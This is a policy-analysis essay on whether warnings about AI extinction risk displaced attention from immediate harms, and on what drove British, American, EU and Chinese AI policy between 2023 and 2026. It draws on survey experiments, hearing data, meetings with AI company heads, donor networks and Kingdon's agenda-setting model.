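Discussion of AI risk did not lead directly to legislation. In the 128 countries Stanford HAI tracked, the number of AI-related laws passed fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023. Among those with substantial AI content, two were mainly about civil rights, two about employment and two about national security. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they give no sign that security had displaced other concerns.

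Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 18 witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress in 2022 and 131 in 2023. From 2017 to 2025, the House heard 49 witnesses on national security and defence and 53 on three other topics: 20 on risks to users and their rights, 18 on privacy and legal questions, and 15 on education and the workforce.

Industry's share of witnesses in both chambers rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025. This gives some support to critics' worry about corporate influence, but companies may have gained that influence without help from talk of extinction. The share of "other" witnesses, including civil society groups, also rose, from 26% to 38%, while the shares of academics and government officials fell.

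### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total:

- Study 1: 3,000 Americans
- Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons
- Study 3: 4,800 Americans

The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To make the headlines consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

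The table gives the change in average rating among people who read about existential risk, compared with those who read nothing.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28, significant | Not asked | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18, significant | Not asked | +0.12 |
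| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means significant at the usual 5% level after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four would probably have passed by luck alone.

If the charge held for individuals, the last three rows would be negative. Five of the six figures are positive, though most are too small or uncertain to mean much. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which is the largest change in the table and narrowly missed significance after correction. The fall did not recur in the larger third study, but that study's participants were all American and rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, so it was not an exact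 repeat.

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction from immediate harms. This finding is sound for a single reading of five headlines, but months of alarming news might have a different effect. Participants recruited through a survey website may also not react like other people.

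### Officials' time and money

Even a perfect study of the public would not show what happened inside governments. A participant can rate both kinds of risk ten out of ten, but a minister with room for one bill, or an official with ten staff, has to prioritize. Officials may also work on a subject because the prime minister has announced a summit on it, regardless of what they or voters worry about most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open how institutions set agendas, spend money and recruit experts.

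To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many officials and how much money each government assigned to each risk before and after 2023. No government has published these figures, and the partial evidence is mixed.

The Senate's nine insight forums are a reasonable sample of how senior American legislators spent their time on AI in late 2023. One dealt mainly with long-term and catastrophic risk, while others covered the workforce, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright. At the Bletchley summit, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control. The organisers had reasons for this narrow agenda, but preparing the summit still took months of officials' time.

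There is no sign that Britain's spending on catastrophic AI risk used money that regulators would otherwise have received, although this spending looks like the critics' best evidence. The taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute had ten times as much money as existing regulators got for AI skills. But ministers had first meant the taskforce's money mainly for building British models, so the change of purpose displaced an industrial plan. Ministers had given regulators no comparable sum before anyone in government talked about extinction.

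The clearest losses for the older concerns came in 2025 and 2026, when governments were talking less about extinction and more about growth. President Trump's repeal of the 2023 order ended both its civil rights work and its reporting duty, and the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses largely because technical standards were late. The British institute dropped bias as a focus but kept loss of control. This was the kind of displacement critics had described, though it was limited to one institution's programme and ministers justified it by national security.

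## What caused the changes

Many critics of the extinction warnings blamed AI companies or a few wealthy donors for bringing the subject to ministers' attention, while officials usually pointed to the technology or to scientists. Six explanations are common, and they predict different things, so they can be tested against dates and comparisons.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Public attention after ChatGPT | Governments move soon after the release, on the subjects people worry about |
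| Evidence of new capabilities | Governments move after a model does something new and dangerous, and their measures address that danger |
| Warnings by scientists | Governments move after the warnings, cite them and take up the same risks |
| Access and lobbying by companies | Governments meet the companies and then adopt what they want |
| Advisers and donors already worried about catastrophic risk | Governments move where such people hold posts, and adopt proposals they wrote beforehand |
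| Rivalry between states for leadership | Governments choose measures that bring industry or prestige, and drop those that would slow their own developers |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, the American political scientist John Kingdon concluded that policy changes when three things come together: a problem that officials recognise, a proposal that specialists have already worked out, and a political opportunity, such as a new leader or a change in the public mood. Specialists often have the proposal first and wait for a problem it might solve. These opportunities are brief, so a lot depends on "policy entrepreneurs", who put their time and reputation into bringing the three together.

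The model is easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any new policy had a problem, a proposal and an opportunity behind it. But it also predicts that alarm will achieve little without an agreed proposal, which fits what happened in Congress in 2023. Christodorescu and colleagues count more than a dozen hearings and more than 50 AI bills in the year to October 2023. Senators were alarmed but had not agreed on any of their many proposals, and no law on frontier models followed.

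### What the dates rule out

ChatGPT was four months old and already famous when the British white paper came out on 29 March 2023. Ministers still called rules for foundation models premature, so public attention alone had not been enough to change the British position. The white paper is weaker evidence about the effects of GPT-4 and the pause letter, which were only one or two weeks old. Officials take months to write and clear a white paper, so this one probably reflects what they thought that winter.

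Ten weeks later, on 7 June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the safety summit. During those ten weeks, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, the G7 met in Hiroshima, the heads of three AI companies visited Downing Street, and the extinction statement was published. A Verdict (2023) timeline from the week of the announcement linked Sunak's "hasty reversal" to the G7 talks and the statement. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) also says policy-makers panicked after the statement.

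The extinction statement cannot have started the British change, because it came out on 30 May and Downing Street had already referred to "existential threats" on 24 May. It may have made the summit easier to announce. The reversal was also only partial, because Sunak changed what the government said about the risk and what its taskforce did but kept the white paper's position on new rules.

The Council of the EU agreed on duties for general-purpose AI six days after ChatGPT's release, but officials had finished the text before the release, so ChatGPT did not cause those duties. Negotiators added a stricter tier for the most capable models in the autumn of 2023. Nearly all the listed possible causes had happened by then, so the dates do not show what caused that addition. China's regulators had also covered text-generating software in rules issued five days before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT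 probably explains the speed of their next draft better than their decision to regulate.

Advances in AI capabilities also don't fully explain when governments changed their positions. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs that OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The model existed for more than six months before the public or most officials heard of it. A capability can affect policy only after somebody demonstrates or describes it, so its effect depends partly on companies, scientists and journalists.

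### The meetings of May 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and President Biden dropped in. The White House's summary (2023) lists risks to "safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs, and democratic values". *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023) names much the same dangers. Neither text mentions extinction, biological weapons or loss of control.

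The discussion covered openness about AI systems, ways to test them, and protection against attackers. Eleven weeks later, the companies addressed all three in their voluntary commitments and also promised to test for biological, chemical and radiological risks. Either officials became more worried about such risks between May and July, or they were already worried and left the subject out of a press release. The second explanation is quite possible, since Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, attended the discussion.

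American officials have said little in public about what changed their minds. When the executive order came out, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. Reed was promoting the order, and his account does not explain specific provisions such as the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

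The evidence from Britain is better. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the joint statement, UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The statement also describes Britain as "well placed to lead" international talks on safeguards. Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai of Google. UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) is mostly about growth and Britain's hopes of becoming a science and technology superpower.

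TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the first meeting, citing two people with knowledge of it. After polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the visitors by saying he wanted to discuss the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, invited them to a summit, and got them to agree to give the government early access to their models.

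One detail is hard to fit with the dates, because the declaration came out six days after the meeting. The company heads may already have signed it and told Sunak, or the witnesses may have confused two memories. The rest of the account agrees with the official statement.

Ritchie and colleagues describe the companies as more active. In their history, the three visitors discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit in London on the ethics of AI in 2018. Both accounts could be true, since Sunak could have raised the subject himself and still taken his guests' suggestion about what to do.

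In his London Tech Week speech on 12 June, Sunak gave scientists some of the credit, saying that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about dangers that ranged up to "the most extreme risks of all". The speech is the most direct evidence that warnings influenced the British government, although Sunak may have cited experts to defend a decision he had already made.

Clifford gave MPs a different official reason that November. He said existing systems had surprised their creators, and that companies would release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to build as GPT-4. More spending reliably produced more capable models, but nobody could say in advance what the new ones would be able to do, and almost anyone would be able to use them. He also said the risk from existing models was relatively low. The government's own account therefore supports only a weaker version of the capability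 explanation, in which officials acted because they expected dangerous abilities, though they had not yet seen them.

The companies' influence is clearer after the Downing Street meeting, when they had a large say in how Britain tested their models, though they did not stop the testing. TIME reports that British officials asked for the models' weights and that the companies refused, because giving their most valuable property to one government would lead others to ask for it too. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake. They did get the companies to promise not to keep logs of the government's tests.

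### Donors and advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published the most detailed investigation of donors' influence on American AI policy, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about Open Philanthropy, a funder that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about catastrophic risk from AI.

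Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for fellows who would work on technology policy in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped start, ran the scheme. More than a dozen AI fellows worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who worked with majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI each had a Horizon fellow in their office, as did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license the developers of advanced models. Open Philanthropy also gave the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity.

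Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to speculative dangers would lead to unsuitable laws, and that licences would entrench the leading companies. Other critics pointed to conflicts of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Most of those named replied:

- Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk, pursue particular policies or direct fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document of 2022 had said the scheme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it expected no particular worldview.
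- Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive. It argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.
- RAND said its donors had no influence on its findings.
- Senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions. One of the four fellows worked mainly on biotechnology.

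The money and the posts prove that the network had access, but its influence also depends on what became of its proposals. Jeff Alstott of RAND wrote a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. In April 2023 he emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a separate network of policy groups, and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Blumenthal proposed licences that September, but Congress never adopted them, and Schumer and the three senators with Horizon fellows left the regulation of frontier models out of their main recommendations. The network also did not represent a single industry interest, since Altman wanted licences and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them.

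The executive order is a stronger case. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* claims that RAND heavily shaped it. The article is hostile and relies on Politico's reporting, so it adds little independent evidence, but the claim is plausible. Alstott and RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had both worked in Biden's White House, so their former colleagues had good reason to ask for their advice, whoever was paying for RAND's research. Supporters and critics of the fellowships told Politico that Washington had too few technical staff of its own, which gave influence to anyone who could supply them.

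### Advisers in London and Brussels

Politico wrote that researchers linked to effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. British campaigners and journalists described specific connections. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) pointed out that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) examined Paul Christiano, an adviser to the taskforce who had worked at OpenAI and had advised Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI. The science department did not answer the newspaper's question about whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

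The appointments mostly came too late to explain the government's change of position, though the questions about conflicts of interest are fair. The government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair on 18 June 2023, eleven days after Sunak announced the summit, and introduced the advisory board in September. The appointees shaped what the taskforce did next, but ministers must already have been worried to pick Hogarth, who had written a famous essay on the dangers of AI.

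Clifford is the exception, and he fits Kingdon's idea of a policy entrepreneur well. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading companies and helped design the taskforce in spring 2023, according to TIME. He fits the critics' picture less well, because he told MPs that he rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks and counted bias as a safety issue.

People who make this argument seldom mention the EU, although it may be the best example. The Future of Life Institute was one of several groups that had pointed out the draft AI Act's gap on general-purpose models before the Council wrote its first provision on them. Uuk, who works at the institute, later helped to shape the rules on systemic risk. The institute's influence on the Council's draft is uncertain, but it had at least raised its concerns before the public cared about the issue.

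### The same shock in four places

ChatGPT reached all four governments within a few months. If the shock alone had determined the response, they would have done similar things. Kingdon's three conditions explain the differences better:

| Government | What officials already had | Political opportunity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A plan for national capability in foundation models | A prime minister looking for growth and a role in the world | An institute and a summit, but no law |
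| United States | A voluntary framework for AI risk, and a defence statute from 1950 | A willing president and a divided Congress | Promises and an executive order |
| European Union | A draft law with a provision on general-purpose AI | Negotiations still under way | Binding law |
| China | Rules on algorithms and synthetic content | Party leaders who wanted more AI development | New rules on content, which regulators eased before issuing them |

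Britain already had a proposal from the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised ministers. According to the council's paper *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), it had urged ministers in a December 2022 memo to build national capability quickly. The first of seven functions the council proposed was a "proving ground" for rigorously testing what foundation models could and could not do. Its members were thinking mainly about growth, public services, bias and false information. They had not designed a body to look for loss of control, but a government that suddenly wanted one could use much of their plan.

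In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute proposed that the new taskforce report directly to the prime minister and that the government dissolve the AI Council, whose members had helped make the case for the taskforce.

Rivalry between countries explains much of the rest. Britain had neither America's hold over the industry nor the EU's large market, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, so a British law would have had less effect abroad than a summit. Verdict reports that after the Downing Street meeting, officials told the Financial Times they wanted a path between "draconian" European law and a "blasé" United States. That November, the New Statesman described Sunak's strategy as light regulation and public investment to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies. He also wanted Britain to lead the world in AI regulation, and holding a safety summit without passing a law served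 both aims.

The United States also wanted to lead. GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* reports some surprise at Bletchley that the American commerce secretary announced an institute so soon after the British one. The commentator wondered why the two countries did not work together and guessed that each wanted its own institute.

In China, rivalry led the party to relax its own rules. Christodorescu and colleagues see the EU as the opposite case, because it imports technology and uses law to shape products designed elsewhere. But rivalry also led France, Germany and Italy to oppose binding duties for models. Rivalry can push a government towards regulation or away from it, depending on whose companies would have to comply.

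Company lobbying in Brussels also worked against the change, and it grew as the rules neared adoption. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry's share of meetings on AI with members of the European Parliament rose from 56% in 2019–2022 to two-thirds in 2023.

### Polls and newspapers

Americans became more worried about AI in 2023. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 38% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, almost the same as a year earlier. By August 2023, the figure had risen to 52%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% agreed that AI could threaten the future of humanity. The timing is equally consistent with politicians following the public and the public following politicians, since by August people had been hearing from worried presidents, prime ministers and company heads for three months.

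The press gives a different picture of what people were reading. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion articles in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI and 74 that were really about it. Three academics then read these and sorted them by whether the main argument concerned a long-term risk, a short-term risk or no risk:

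| Main argument | Articles |
|---|---|
| Long-term risk, such as a threat to human existence | 11 |
| Short-term risk, such as bias or lost jobs | 31 |
| No risk | 32 |

After ChatGPT's release, the number of articles on short-term risks increased most, while the number on long-term risks rose modestly. Academics wrote the largest share of articles overall. Politicians wrote about a dozen, including three on short-term risks and none on long-term risks. Computer scientists also wrote none on long-term risks. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven articles on long-term risks.

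This debate was mostly about bias, jobs and misinformation. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 matches those priorities fairly well, but the British summit matches them very badly. The sample is small, comes from one country and reflects what editors choose to print, but a debate with these priorities still can't easily explain a turn towards catastrophic risk.

Bruinsma and colleagues also summarise a study of English-language news about generative AI. Coverage jumped after major releases and during policy debates, so journalists were partly following governments. British and Australian articles gave more space to regulation and security, while American articles gave more to business and technology. This matches the difference between the British and American governments, but we can't tell from it whether the coverage or the government positions came first.

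### The American turn of 2026

The possible causes appeared at almost the same time in 2023, which makes their effects hard to separate. The United States later provided a clearer test, because President Trump's administration was initially hostile to most of those causes. In November 2025 David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, blamed American fears of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors linked to effective altruism, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune.

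Sacks cited an Ipsos survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI products did more good than harm. The figures do not support his conclusion very well, because the same survey found similar shares in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), where American donors have spent far less on AI policy.

Seven months later Trump signed an order on testing frontier models. Scientists had been warning about AI throughout his term, the donors had been active for years, and Americans had been worried since 2023, without much effect on the White House. The new factor was Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too good at cyberattacks to release.

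The content of Trump's order supports the capability explanation as much as its date does. Mythos had shown skill at cyberattacks, and the order's tests cover only cyberattacks. Biden's 2023 order also covered biological and nuclear weapons and evasion of human control. No model had clearly shown those abilities at the time, but the list resembles what scientists and advisers had been warning about. Three months after signing his order, Trump was still calling the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, so the warnings about extinction had evidently not persuaded him.

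Mythos's capabilities may not fully explain the change, for two reasons. First, companies' access to the White House also played a part. The White House learned of the danger from the company that built the model, and developers got much of what they wanted, including voluntary tests and a shorter period of government access than the draft had allowed. Second, governments can respond differently to the same capability. Mythos also worried officials in London and Brussels, but neither the UK nor the EU passed a new law on frontier models that summer. The EU already had one, and British ministers were still waiting for other countries.

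### The explanations ranked

The table ranks the explanations by how well the evidence supports each as a cause of the government's change, with 1 the best supported.

| Explanation | Britain, 2023 | United States, 2023 | United States, 2026 | European Union, 2023 | China, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| New capabilities | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Scientists' warnings | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
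| Company access and lobbying | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Worried advisers and donors | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Rivalry for leadership | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

In Britain, warnings and rivalry were almost equally important. Warnings best explain why Sunak took up catastrophic risk within those ten weeks, and rivalry best explains why he chose a summit and an institute. Fear of losing industry may also explain why his successors never passed a law. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Labour worried about American investment, and quote Peter Kyle, then science secretary, urging "a bit of sense of humility" towards companies that spent more on innovation than the British state.

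In the EU, public attention ranks first because it turned a technical gap that specialists already knew about into the main dispute of the negotiations. It explains the urgency, but the scientists' warnings better explain why the final text singled out the most capable models. The ranking for China applies only to the binding rules of 2023. For the later warnings about loss of control, scientists would rank first, because several of China's most respected researchers had made the same argument to the country's leaders or in public.

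Of the five rankings, the American one for 2026 is the most certain. The American one for 2023 is the least certain, because nobody outside Biden's White House knows who first suggested most of the executive order's rules on frontier models, and because scientists and advisers were often the same people or worked together. The public can begin to request that administration's records in January 2030.
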